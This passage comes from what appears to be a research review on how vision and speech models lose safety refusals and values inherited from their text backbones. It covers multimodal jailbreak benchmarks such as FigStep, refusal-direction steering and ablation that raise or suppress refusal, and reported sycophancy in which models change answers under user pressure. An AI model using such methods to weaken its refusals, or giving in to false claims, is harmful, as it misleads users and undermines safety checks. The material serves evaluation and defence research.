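| Spirit LM | Discrete tokens | 56.1 | 27.2 |

The JALMBench paper argues that discrete tokens preserve text alignment better, mainly because GLM-4-Voice behaved almost the same on text and speech. However, another table in the paper gives GLM-4-Voice's rate on speech as 26.4%, which would make the gap almost 8 points. Qwen2-Audio, which uses continuous vectors, also behaved almost the same on both, and VITA-1.5 nearly eliminated the gap seen in VITA-1.0 without switching to tokens. Spirit LM gave fewer harmful answers to speech, but the researchers attribute this to its poor understanding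 of audio.

Other speech studies disagree about the size of the loss. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models refused harmful requests about as often in speech as in text. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) found that most models did worse with speech. In SALMONN 7B, the share of non-refusals rose by 67 percentage points, but unsafe answers rose by only 4.5. As with images, much of the apparent loss depends on whether an evaluator counts missing refusals or harmful answers.

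Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni are the most closely matched speech models. According to *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, both use a Qwen2.5-7B backbone and an encoder from the Whisper family. Before the researchers fine-tuned either model, Audio Flamingo 3 gave harmful answers to 7.7% of spoken AdvBench requests and Qwen2.5-Omni to 0.2%. Their connectors and training both differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the connector alone.

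### An experiment that would isolate design

To find out how much the connector matters, a developer could build all four designs from the same aligned backbone, vision encoder and training data. Training each design once with the backbone frozen and once with it unfrozen gives eight models.

In the discrete-token design, the tokeniser should quantise the vectors that the other three designs receive, so that all four use the same encoder. In the frozen version, the developer would train only the new embedding rows and would prevent the model from producing image tokens in its answers.

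Some differences between the models come with the designs and need separate checks. A query transformer normally passes far fewer vectors to the language model than a projection adapter does, so testing an extra query transformer with as many queries as the adapter has vectors would show whether the number matters. The connectors also differ greatly in size, and testing a larger projection adapter would help separate the effect of size from that of design. The developer should choose learning rates by visual ability alone, because choosing them by refusal would favour whichever design was tuned most.

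The evaluator would then measure text-side and image-side loss in every model with the same matched requests. The four frozen models should show no text-side loss. If their image-side losses differ, the connector is the likely cause, because the backbone's weights are identical. Comparing each frozen model with its unfrozen version shows how much changing the backbone affects the losses in that design. If, for example, unfreezing lowers text refusal by 30 points with a projection adapter but only 5 with cross-attention, advice about freezing would depend on the connector. If the drop is about the same in every design, developers can choose a connector and decide whether to freeze the backbone separately.

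This comparison also needs the usual checks for image understanding and over-refusal. Training a ninth model on the same questions and answers, but without the images, would show how much of the loss of alignment on text prompts comes from further training itself.

Each model needs several training runs because the IDEFICS results varied so much. Three runs for each of the eight models makes 24. If each run takes as long as Lee, Kim and colleagues' LLaMA-2 experiment, about six hours on four H100 GPUs, the total is roughly 576 GPU-hours, although query transformers and cross-attention layers may need longer training. The test would need about 400 harmful requests to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 50% and 60%. Fewer would be enough if the models tend to refuse the same requests.

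Researchers could start without training new models by running refusal tests on existing pairs, such as the original LLaVA-1.5 and the versions from *ViCA*. This would compare two ways of processing an image on the same backbone, though only with the backbone unfrozen.

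## Finding where refusal fails inside the model

Refusal rates measure how often a vision-language model refuses harmful requests, but not what goes wrong inside the model when it answers one. To find out, researchers read the model's activations, the vectors that each layer passes to the next. They usually read them at the last position of the input, where the model computes the first word of its answer. They then change those activations and check whether refusal returns. This second step matters more, because a pattern in the activations can accompany a lost refusal without causing it.

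### Calculating a refusal direction

The calculation starts with typed requests: harmful ones that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. At a chosen layer, the researcher averages the last-position activations of each group and subtracts one average from the other:

d = mean(refused) − mean(answered)

r = d / ‖d‖

Dividing d by its length gives a direction r of length 1. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* uses this method, excluding harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused.

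Real activations contain thousands of numbers. This invented example uses two.

| Typed request | Response | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | Refuses | (3, 5) |
| Harmful B | Refuses | (5, 5) |
| Harmless A | Answers | (0, 1) |
| Harmless B | Answers | (2, 1) |

The averages are (4, 5) for the refused requests and (1, 1) for the answered ones. The difference d is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r is (0.6, 0.8). An activation's refusal reading is its dot product with r. The average refused request has a reading of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4, and the average answered request has a reading of 1.4. The midpoint, 3.9, is a rough dividing line for typed requests.

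Suppose that a harmful request has the activation (4, 5) when typed, and that moving its harmful content into an image shifts the activation by (1, −7), to (5, −2). The reading falls from 6.4 to 1.4, the same as for the average harmless request. The shift is the sum of two parts. The first, (−3, −4), points opposite to the refusal direction. The second, (4, −3), is at right angles to the refusal direction, so it doesn't affect the reading. It could encode what the picture shows, or only that there is a picture.

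One explanation for why refusal weakens on image inputs is that the whole shift in activations matters, because it moves them away from any that text produces. Another is that only the part of the shift along the refusal direction matters. A third is that the harm is represented somewhere in the model's activations but doesn't trigger a refusal.

### Activations outside the region of text

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, argue that a backbone learns to refuse within the range of activations that text produces, and that images shift activations out of this range. The shift they describe happens inside the language model, so it is different from the distance between image vectors and word embeddings at the connector.

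Researchers tested two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and ShareGPT4V on 1,110 harmful typed requests from the VLSafe dataset, each paired with a harmless picture that the model did not need in order to answer. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe responses to 61.5% of the requests with the original pictures and 56.9% with a blank image. The rate fell to 5.5% when a caption replaced the picture and to 1.9% with the request alone. On a two-dimensional plot of the activations, inputs with images formed a separate group from text-only inputs, even when the image was blank or noisy.

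The plot doesn't show that the separation causes the unsafe answers, since any model that can use pictures has to represent them somehow. The correction that Liu and colleagues propose, CMRM, is a better test. It estimates the effect of a meaningless image and removes it:

h′ = h(request, image) + α [h(request) − h(request, meaningless image)]

Here h is the activation at the last position and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a meaningless image shifts the typed request in the example by (1, −6). With α = 1, the correction moves the image request from (5, −2) to (4, 4), which raises its reading from 1.4 to 5.6.

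The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses on VLSafe when the researchers calculated a separate correction for each request.

| Model | With image | With image, corrected | Request alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.53 | 3.15 | 1.91 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 31.80 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| ShareGPT4V | 57.09 | 1.46 | 4.13 |

LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on science questions fell only from 68.0 to 66.1, so the correction did not work by disabling the model. But doubling the correction's strength pushed the activations past the text group and damaged the answers.

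These results are good evidence that the image's shift suppressed refusal in these models, though part of the success follows from the formula. If the picture in the request is as meaningless as the one used to measure the shift, subtracting the shift largely restores the text-only activation. Applying a single average shift to other requests is a harder test. Liu and colleagues measured an average shift on VLSafe and applied it to 330 requests from another dataset, which cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of unsafe responses from 21.5% to 6.1%.

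Any large disturbance might also change a model's answers, so the comparison needs a control. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026) includes one. Refusal reached 61.9% after removing the average image shift, but only 15.9% after removing a random direction of the same size.

CMRM removes the whole shift, so it can't show which part weakens refusal. The VLSafe requests also state the harm in words, so the experiment explains why an accompanying picture weakens refusal but not why a model misses harm shown only in the picture.

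### A shift towards "safe"

*Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) makes the narrower claim that images move activations towards those of safe text. To make a text-only version of each request, the researchers replaced the image with a caption. They then took the difference in activations between the two versions as the shift caused by the image.

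In LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, a simple classifier using activations from the middle layers distinguished safe from unsafe text-only requests with about 90% accuracy. A classifier trained and tested on requests with images was only about 65% accurate. When applied to requests with images, the classifier trained on text-only requests labelled about 95% of the safe ones and 70% of the unsafe ones as safe.

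They then compared the shift caused by the image with the direction from unsafe to safe text, which is the reverse of a refusal direction. The cosine between the two was above 0.7 for harmful requests that the models answered and below 0.2 for those they refused. In the invented example it is 0.71. This pattern is suggestive, but Zou and colleagues had sorted the requests by outcome. One would expect activations that lead to an answer to lean towards "safe" whatever the cause.

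Their correction, ShiftDC, removes only the part of the shift that lies along the safe direction:

x′ = x − [(m · s) / ‖s‖²] s

Here x is the activation with the image, m is the image's shift, and s is the direction from unsafe to safe text. In the example, the correction removes (−3, −4) and keeps (4, −3). The activation moves from (5, −2) to (8, 2), and its reading returns to 6.4.

That is exactly the reading of the typed version. ShiftDC's formula guarantees this match for every request, so the correction depends on what the caption mentions. If the caption says "a white bottle" and leaves out the word "bleach", the correction can't restore the missing sign of danger.

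The table shows attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which Zou and colleagues measured by searching for refusal phrases.

| Test | With image (%) | After ShiftDC (%) | Typed request (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench, generated pictures | 45.4 | 38.0 | 49.2 |
| MM-SafetyBench, written phrases | 69.3 | 39.7 | 49.2 |
| FigStep | 62.4 | 8.5 | – |

On the written phrases, the rate also fell by 27 to 29 points in LLaVA-1.6-34B, MiniGPT-4, ShareGPT4V and Qwen-VL. Visual ability barely changed, and the number of harmless requests misclassified as unsafe rarely rose.

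ShiftDC restores many refusals while leaving most of the image's effect in place, so it is stronger evidence than CMRM that movement along the refusal direction matters. But it does more than undo the damage from images, because it also lowered the attack success rate for the generated pictures, which was already below the rate for typed requests. Zou and colleagues compared ShiftDC with other defences but not with a random direction, so it is unclear how much of the improvement is specific to the direction they chose.

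### Newer models can shift the other way

Zou and colleagues found that even a blank image moved activations towards "safe". The later blank-image study found that a blank image made more model settings stricter than looser, so the shift towards "safe" isn't a general rule. Zhang and colleagues also looked inside five of the models in that study.

Their clearest causal test used Qwen3-VL-8B, which becomes stricter. They measured the average change a blank image makes to the last-position activation in layer 18 of 36. They then added this change to the activations for typed harmless requests and subtracted it from those for harmless requests with a blank image.

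| Condition | Refusals out of 100 harmless requests |
|---|---|
| Typed request | 44 |
| Typed request, image's change added | 65 |
| Typed request, random change added | 39 |
| Blank image | 81 |
| Blank image, image's change removed | 64 |
| Blank image, random change removed | 79 |

The image led to 37 more refusals. Adding the shift it caused at one position in one layer reproduced 21 of these, and removing that shift reversed 17. The random changes had small effects that could easily be due to chance. So the shift an image causes can produce refusal as well as suppress it.

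Zhang and colleagues also calculated a refusal signal from text and used it to predict how the blank image would change each model's refusals of harmless requests. In the version of LLaVA-1.5-7B retrained on cleaned data, the signal accounted for 81% of the fall in refusals. In a second version, whose training data included safety examples, refusals rose by 15 points but the signal hardly changed. Kimi-VL showed a similar mismatch, so an unchanged signal doesn't prove that the image had no effect.

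### Harm that the model registers but does not act on

The third explanation is that the failure occurs between recognising harm and refusing. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier work on text-only models found a harmfulness signal at the end of the request and a separate refusal signal at the end of the whole input, after the markers that close the user's turn. A refusal direction calculated from refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones mixes the two signals.

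Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* that vision-language models check for safety before they have understood the input. They looked for attention heads that mattered for refusing harmful requests but not for answering harmless ones, and found most of them in the early layers. Without the five most important heads, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 59% of the harmful requests it had previously refused. In MiniGPT-v2, however, harmful and harmless inputs did not form separate groups until around layer 15, and they mixed again in later layers.

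Two problems weaken this evidence. The harmful and harmless inputs came from different benchmarks, so the groups might reflect differences in image or question style rather than in harmfulness. Removing early heads can also disturb every later layer, so the decision to refuse might not happen in those heads.

The correction, SASA, feeds information from the middle layers back into earlier ones, then uses a classifier to detect risk before the model answers. It reduced attack success by an average of 97%. Because the classifier learned from labelled examples, this result shows that the activations contain usable information about harm, but not that the model's own refusal mechanism has started working again.

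The blank-image study gives cleaner evidence that a refusal can fail after the model has processed the request normally. In most of the models, the image came after the typed request. These models process input from left to right, so the image couldn't change the activations at the words of the request, but it still clearly shifted refusal in 14 of the 19 settings with this order.

Zhang and colleagues then prevented every position after the image from attending to it. MiMo-VL had refused 93.9% of harmful requests given as text alone and 67.9% when a blank image was added. With attention to the image blocked, it refused 96.0%. In this model the image comes after the request, so the image must have lowered refusal by affecting how the model processed the closing markers or the answer, not the request itself.

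That result concerns harm stated in words. The best evidence on harm shown in pictures comes from Li and colleagues, who searched ten models for individual neurons that drive refusal. They replaced each candidate neuron's activation with its average on harmless requests and measured how much the probability of refusal words fell.

For typed requests, they found an average of 88 such neurons per model, less than 0.01% of the total. Silencing them lowered refusal by 9 to 33 percentage points on requests similar to those used in the search. For harmful pictures with a neutral question, the same search found zero to nine neurons per model, and silencing these had no consistent effect. Only silencing the neurons found with typed requests reliably reduced refusal across the different kinds of image.

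Li and colleagues also found that about five directions captured the safety information in text, while at least 50 were needed for images. One interpretation is that the model refuses both harmful text and harmful images through a small mechanism learned from text, and that harmful images activate it only weakly because the evidence of harm is spread across many directions. This would also help explain why a simple classifier performed poorly on images in the study by Zou and colleagues.

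### What all images have in common

Even so, a refusal direction calculated from text can separate harmful from harmless images in recent models. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* asked Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5 to caption safe and unsafe images while amplifying each activation's existing component along that direction. At most layers, this made the models refuse more of the unsafe images than of the safe ones.

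But it also made them refuse many safe images. At one layer of Gemma 3, the refusal rate on safe images reached 96.4%. The researchers traced the problem to a component that the activations for all images share, which pointed towards refusal whatever the picture showed. They estimated this component by averaging the activations for images of random plain colours, then subtracted it.

Suppose that the refusal direction from the earlier example, (0.6, 0.8), belongs to a model of this kind.

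| Image | Activation | Reading | After subtracting (6, 8) | New reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain colours, average | (6, 8) | 10.0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Harmless photograph | (5, 7) | 8.6 | (−1, −1) | −1.4 |
| Harmful photograph | (8, 9) | 12.0 | (2, 1) | 2.0 |

Before the subtraction, both photographs have readings far above 3.9, the dividing line for text, so strengthening those readings pushes the model towards refusing both. Afterwards, only the harmful photograph has a positive reading.

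The researchers' method, MARS, strengthens only positive readings, at one layer that it selects using text. The table shows refusal rates on 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe images. Before the correction, none of the models refused more than 0.5% of the safe images.

| Model | Unsafe images, before (%) | Unsafe images, with MARS (%) | Safe images, with MARS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 18.2 | 43.3 | 1.3 |
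| Molmo2 | 0.2 | 68.1 | 7.3 |
| InternVL3.5 | 11.2 | 70.4 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3-VL | 14.2 | 78.5 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | 22.9 | 51.1 | 0.6 |

Pushing activations towards refusal should produce more refusals. The gap in refusal rates between unsafe and safe images is more informative, because it shows that the activations already contained information about harm that the models weren't using. The subtraction was essential in some models. Without it, Molmo2 refused 97.1% of the unsafe images and 99.2% of the safe ones.

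These results support the third explanation, with two reservations. Describing an unsafe picture isn't always harmful, so the low refusal rates before the correction don't always mean that alignment was lost. The method also damaged one model's general ability, cutting Qwen3.5's score on the MMMU benchmark from 50.8% to 38.2%.

The findings also suggest that a dividing line learned from text can mislead when applied to images. Gemma 3's activations pointed towards refusal on safe images, yet the unmodified model refused only 0.1% of them. Similarly, the text classifier used by Zou and colleagues labelled most image requests as safe, but it may have detected a component common to all images rather than a mistaken judgement about each request. Their correction is better evidence than the classifier because it changed the models' behaviour.

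### Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-v1.6 and Phi-3-Vision

The refusal direction is also clearer in some models than in others. *When Safety Overrides Vision*, published in August 2026, compared Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-v1.6-7B and Phi-3-Vision on harmless questions about images. The researchers told the models to decline whenever they were unsure, then calculated a direction for each model from the questions it declined and those it answered. The two groups separated clearly in Qwen3-VL and less clearly in LLaVA-v1.6, and they largely overlapped in Phi-3-Vision.

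Weakening the direction made all three models decline less often, including Phi-3-Vision, which declined 33% of questions on the VQA-v2 benchmark, down from 44%. A direction can therefore influence behaviour even when it separates the groups poorly. Changes in later layers had larger effects than changes in earlier ones.

The results only partly support the researchers' conclusion that the models had kept the visual evidence and merely withheld the answers. When Qwen3-VL declined less on POPE, a test of whether objects are present in an image, its correct answers rose from 41% to 68%, but its wrong answers rose from 3% to 33%. Much of its caution had therefore been justified. The study also examined uncertainty about harmless questions, not refusal of harmful requests, which might look different inside the same models.

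### The decoder, the connector and the vision encoder

Han, Choi and Takahashi (2026), in *Where Is Rank-1 DiM Refusal Intervenable in Multimodal LM Derivatives?*, found that they could alter refusal in the text decoder (the language-model part of a vision-language model), but the same method didn't work in vision encoders or connectors. They caution that refusal may still be represented there in a form their method doesn't reach.

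*Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models* (Karamat, Hassan and Chamon, 2026), published a month earlier, did find an effect in a vision encoder. Altering activations in the early layers of Qwen3-VL-4B's encoder could raise or lower refusal. But the setting that raised refusal of unsafe images from 84% to 96% also raised refusal of safe ones from 32% to 88%. In the encoder's later layers, safe and unsafe images were easy to tell apart, but moving activations along the direction that separated them had little effect on refusal. A direction that clearly separates safe from unsafe images therefore may not control the model's behaviour.

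Changing the encoder also changes the decoder's input, so the extra refusals may have come from a distorted representation of the image rather than from a refusal mechanism in the encoder. The earlier activation-patching result for the projector doesn't contradict Han and colleagues' result, because that study replaced the projector's whole output, while Han and colleagues altered a single direction.

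### An order for the checks

An evaluator with access to the weights can use these methods to narrow down where refusal fails. The checks that take the least work come first, and the result of each determines how to interpret the next.

1. Run the matched-request comparison described earlier, including the neutral question about the image. If the model can't describe the harmful content, the problem is perception, and correcting the refusal direction is unlikely to make the model refuse the right images.

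2. Calculate the refusal direction from typed requests in the finished model, then test it on other typed requests. Adding the direction should raise refusals more than adding a random direction of the same length. If it doesn't, readings along it can't be trusted. If the same test works in the original backbone, vision training has probably changed the refusal mechanism itself, and the repair has to address the weights.

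3. Measure the average activation for plain-coloured images and subtract it from the image requests. If harmful and harmless images then separate along the refusal direction, information about harm has reached the decoder in a form that refusal learned from text could use. If they still overlap although the model describes them correctly, the information may be spread over many directions, and training on harmful images is more promising than adjusting one direction.

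4. Replace the image with an accurate caption and compare the activations. If the image lowers the refusal reading, remove only that part of the shift, as ShiftDC does. A return of refusals, with no such change for a random direction, points to movement along the refusal direction as a cause. If refusals return only after removal of the whole shift, as in CMRM, the direction doesn't capture everything that matters. If the image leaves the reading unchanged but the model still answers, the failure may lie in later layers or at later positions. Blocking attention from those positions to the image tests the second possibility.

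5. Repeat any successful correction on harmless images and on a test of visual ability, to rule out a lower refusal threshold or a loss of understanding as the reason for the new refusals.

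## Checking values other than refusal

A vision-language model can refuse every harmful request that its backbone refused and still answer questions that test moral judgement, honesty or fairness differently. Most of these questions are harmless, so the model has no reason to refuse them.

### What refusal tests miss

*MultiTrust* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 models, most of them now old. When users' questions contained stereotypes, the models declined to answer 93.79% of the time on average, even with a relevant picture attached. But when the models were asked whether they agreed with stereotyped statements, their answers varied widely, and they agreed much more often with stereotypes about age than with those about gender, race or religion.

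A high refusal rate can hide bias. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, took prompts from four bias benchmarks, which ask, for example, whether the person in a photograph is a CEO or a secretary. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81% to 100% of them, depending on the benchmark, which left few answers to examine. The researchers then attached a photograph presented as the user's own and asked for a story about an imaginary person. The refusals disappeared, and in all 20 models the characters' traits varied with the user's apparent gender and race. For example, the characters were more often mechanics when the photograph showed a man and more often nurses when it showed a woman.

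Refusals can also be biased, which an overall refusal rate would not show. *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (Howard, Fraser and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o declined to describe obese people 4% to 6% of the time, about five times as often as other groups.

### Changes on text alone

Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sight Beyond Text*, provide the clearest comparison of backbones before and after visual instruction tuning. They followed the original LLaVA recipe with 80,000 instruction examples, then removed the vision encoder and connector and tested the language model on text. Ethics tests knowledge of basic moral concepts, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after training all of the backbone's weights.

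| Backbone | Chat training | Ethics, before | Ethics, after | TruthfulQA, before | TruthfulQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | No | 50.4 | 59.1 | 34.1 | 35.8 |
| Vicuna | Yes | 66.6 | 60.4 | 47.0 | 35.8 |
| LLaMA-2 | No | 45.8 | 65.4 | 38.9 | 40.2 |
| LLaMA-2 Chat | Yes | 58.5 | 65.2 | 44.6 | 41.0 |

Tu and colleagues conclude that visual instruction tuning tends to improve truthfulness and ethics. That is true of the two backbones without chat training, but Vicuna got worse on both tests and LLaMA-2 Chat became less truthful.

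The more important result for inheritance is that each chat model scored almost the same as its base model after tuning, so almost none of what chat training had added on these tests remained. Vicuna had led LLaMA by 13 points on TruthfulQA and 16 on Ethics. After tuning, the two were tied on TruthfulQA, and Vicuna led by about one point on Ethics. LLaMA-2 Chat's leads over LLaMA-2 also nearly vanished.

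LLaMA-2 Chat's Ethics score rose by almost seven points, but Lee, Kim and colleagues found that a similar recipe made the same backbone much less likely to refuse harmful requests. A model's knowledge of moral concepts can therefore improve while its willingness to refuse declines.

The images caused little of the change. Training on the same instruction text without them gave similar results, and including them added only 2.5 points on average.

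Low-rank updates changed LLaMA-2 Chat's scores by at most about one point. But the resulting model was worse at captioning images than the fully trained one (43.4 against 57.4), so it may have kept its values partly because it learned less.

### The same dilemmas as text and as images

In the visual distraction study, published in March 2026, Yang and colleagues studied the effect of presenting a moral dilemma as a picture. They wrote 23 dilemmas, each ending in a yes-or-no question about whether to act. A program generated 84,240 cases from these by varying the number of lives at stake, the people involved, whether the harm was a means or a side effect, and whether the decision-maker benefited.

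Each case had a typed version and an image version. The image showed the scene in the style of a sandbox video game, with the description of the dilemma written inside the picture. The only typed text with it was an instruction to answer yes or no.

The first test varied the ratio of lives saved to lives sacrificed from 1:10 to 10:1.

| Model | Typed dilemmas | Dilemmas as images |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | Acts in about 10% of cases at 1:10 and 60% at 10:1 | Acts in 30% to 35% at every ratio |
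| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | Acts in about 10% | Acts in nearly all cases at every ratio |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Acts more often as more lives are at stake | Barely distinguishes between saving one life and saving five |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Acts more often as more lives are at stake | Changes less than the 8B model |
| GPT-4o-mini | Acts more often as more lives are at stake | Loses most of its sensitivity to the ratio |
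| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Acts more often as more lives are at stake | Stays sensitive to the ratio |

A second test changed one feature of the people at a time. With typed dilemmas, the models strongly preferred saving humans over animals and the young over the old, and they also favoured women over men and the poor over the rich. With images, nearly all of these preferences shrank towards zero. Yang and colleagues treat this as a loss of values. A weaker preference for women over men could equally be called fairer, though a weaker preference for humans over animals is harder to defend.

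The third test, on the trolley problem, seems to show the reverse. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the characters' attributes accounted for 95% of the measured influence on decisions with images, up from 58% with written captions. The share due to the number of lives fell from about 22% to under 5%. But these are relative shares, so the share due to attributes can rise just because the number of lives matters less. This test also counted combinations of attributes, which the second test did not.

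Measuring refusals would have missed most of this. The study reports refusal rates only for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which refused about 1% of the typed dilemmas and 0.5% of the images in the second test.

### Can its design explain Llama 3.2 Vision's result?

Meta kept Llama 3.2 Vision's language model frozen, so its answers to text-only prompts should match those of its Llama 3.1 backbone. If they do, the change in its judgements comes entirely from the images. The same reasoning doesn't apply to LLaVA and Qwen3-VL, because their training changed the backbone and the study did not test any backbone separately.

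Cross-attention did not keep Llama's judgements stable. The dilemma was written in the picture instead of typed, so the early layers could not process it, and all the information for the decision had to come through the added layers.

Llama's answers moved to a narrow middle range, while LLaVA's moved to nearly always acting. These results don't show whether the connector caused that difference, because Llama is also almost three times as large as LLaVA-v1.6-34B and had much more safety training. Llama also ran on NVIDIA's hosted service, while LLaVA and Qwen3-VL ran with their weights compressed to 4 bits. LLaVA-v1.6-34B and Qwen3-VL-32B behaved very differently, even though both use projection adapters and are similar in size.

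An older result on privacy also shows that freezing the backbone doesn't protect values once an image is present. In *MultiTrust*, Zhang and colleagues asked models for private information that had appeared earlier in a conversation. A version of MiniGPT-4 with a frozen Llama 2 backbone refused every time on text alone, 66.8% of the time with an irrelevant image and 24.0% of the time with a relevant one. LLaVA-NeXT refused less often in all three conditions (51.0%, 25.7% and 1.5%).

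### Misreading, added information and the caption control

A model's answer may change even when its values haven't, because the model misread the image or because the image contains details that the typed version leaves out.

To test this, Yang and colleagues added a third condition, in which each model described the picture and transcribed the writing in it, then answered from its own description and transcription instead of the image. The answers in this caption condition should resemble those given to the image if extra details or reading errors were responsible, and those given to the typed dilemma if the image itself was responsible.

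In the test on the number of lives, the caption answers mostly followed the typed ones, so misreading and added information can't explain most of the flattening. The results for the other features were more mixed. The table shows how each feature changed the log odds of acting, where a negative number means the feature made the model less likely to act.

| Model and feature | Typed | Caption | Image |
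|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B, harm as a means | −0.42 | −0.24 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini, harm as a means | Not significant | −0.02 | +0.15 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B, benefit to the decision-maker | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.46 |

Using harm as a means multiplied Llama's odds of acting by about 0.66 in typed dilemmas and 1.06 in images. Captions produced more than a third of that shift, so the added description accounts for part of it. For LLaVA, captions produced only about a fifth.

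The control depends on accurate transcription. The study reports that every model's transcriptions were more than 95% similar to the original text, but its detailed results show 84% for Llama and 67% for GPT-4o-mini on the trolley cases, partly because refusals to transcribe counted as failures. Both models scored about 99% on the cases that varied the number of lives, so Llama's flat response there is unlikely to result from misreading.

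Captioning removes the image, but it also lets the model write out the dilemma before deciding. When shown the image, the model has to answer yes or no immediately. An evaluator could separate the two effects by having the model transcribe the dilemma and then answer with the image still attached. If its judgements then matched those it gives on typed dilemmas, the difference would be due to answering without transcribing first rather than to the image.

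LLaVA may answer "yes" almost every time because it tends to say yes to questions about pictures. Rewording half of the questions so that "no" means acting would test for this. Presenting the dilemma as text with a blank image would also help, because a blank image alone can change whether a model refuses.

An unchanged judgement can be misleading too. *MM-SCALE* (2026) points out that a model may reach a plausible moral judgement while ignoring the image or relying on hallucinated details. Its human raters therefore recorded whether each judgement depended on the text, the image or both.

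### Social bias

Howard and colleagues compared five vision-language models with their backbones, using sets of synthetic pictures. The pictures in each set showed the same scene and occupation but varied the person's race, gender or physical characteristics, such as age and body type. The vision-language models saw each picture, while the backbones read a sentence describing it. For each set, they subtracted the lowest toxicity score among the answers from the highest, so a larger difference means less equal treatment.

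The gaps in all five models correlated with those in their backbones, at 0.50 to 0.77, which suggests that the models inherited much of the bias. The table shows the gap that the worst tenth of sets exceeded. The Vicuna figures are derived from the published differences.

| What varies in the pictures | Vicuna-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InstructBLIP-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and gender | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
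| Physical characteristics and race | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Physical characteristics and gender | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.33 |

InstructBLIP stayed closer to Vicuna than LLaVA-1.5 did. InstructBLIP's frozen backbone could explain this, but so could its query transformer or its different training data. The researchers also seem to have used the same version of Vicuna as the baseline for both models, and it may not be the version each was built on. For LLaVA-1.5, the comparison mixes the effect of changing the weights with the effect of replacing a sentence with a picture.

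Hirota and colleagues' comparison of a newer pair of models has the same problem. They scored gender bias in the models' stories from 0 (no bias) to 100. Qwen2.5-7B, which was given the user's gender in a typed sentence, scored 21.4, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was given a photograph, scored 27.3. Testing Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the same typed sentence would show how much of the six-point rise came from its training.

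### Agreeing with a user's false claim

The backbone already has some tendency to agree with users. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tested 13 versions of text-only models at different training stages. Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt. Base models seldom changed an answer when the user objected, but every model with later training did. A vision-language model that gives in to users may therefore have inherited this tendency from its chat backbone.

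A user's opinion changes a model's answer more often when the model is given an image than when it is given a written description. In *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025) asked yes-or-no questions about images, then repeated them with a user's opinion added. They ran the same test with a written description in place of each image. The table shows how often the opinion changed the answer.

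| Model | Image (%) | Description (%) |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 19.4 | 13.5 |
| InternVL2-Llama3-76B | 13.1 | 0.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 15.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 8.7 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 12.4 | 7.5 |

Both columns come from the same finished model, so the difference is due to the input and not to changed weights. But the descriptions stated the correct answer, which made them easier than the images. Models also changed their answers more often when Pi and colleagues lowered the image resolution. Part of the gap probably comes from uncertainty about what the picture shows, and a model that changes its answer because it can't see clearly hasn't necessarily become less honest.

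Models also change their moral judgements under pressure. In *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user repeatedly disagreed with 23 open models, which changed their judgements in about 59% of cases on average. The rate was about 97% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-v1.6 with a Vicuna backbone and 17% for the 34-billion-parameter version, which has a different backbone. Both use projection adapters, so the connector type can't explain the 80-point difference. The study did not test the backbones on their own.

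### No study varies only the connector

None of these studies compares connectors on the same backbone with the same training data, so there is no direct evidence that one design preserves values better than another. No published study seems to compare a vision-language model with its own backbone on a political questionnaire, either. The closest is *Beyond Words* (2025), which tests LLaVA-1.6 on cultural values, with the country either named in text or suggested by an image. Both conditions use the language decoder after visual training, so comparing them can't show what that training changed.

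*Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) compared seven vision-language models with their backbones on text-only questions about categories. An evaluator could test the same pairs with moral dilemmas, opinion questions and false claims. The study reports that every vision-language model except LLaVA-1.5 did better than its backbone. Llama 3.2 Vision should have tied with its backbone, Llama 3.1, so the two may have differed in prompts, software or text weights.

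## Restoring refusal after vision has been added

The repair should depend on what testing finds. If the finished model refuses fewer typed requests than its backbone did, changes to the language model's weights have weakened refusal. Changing the connector can't restore it, because typed requests normally bypass the connector. If the model still refuses typed requests but answers the same requests when they come with images, much of the refusal mechanism probably still works, and a smaller change may be enough to trigger it.

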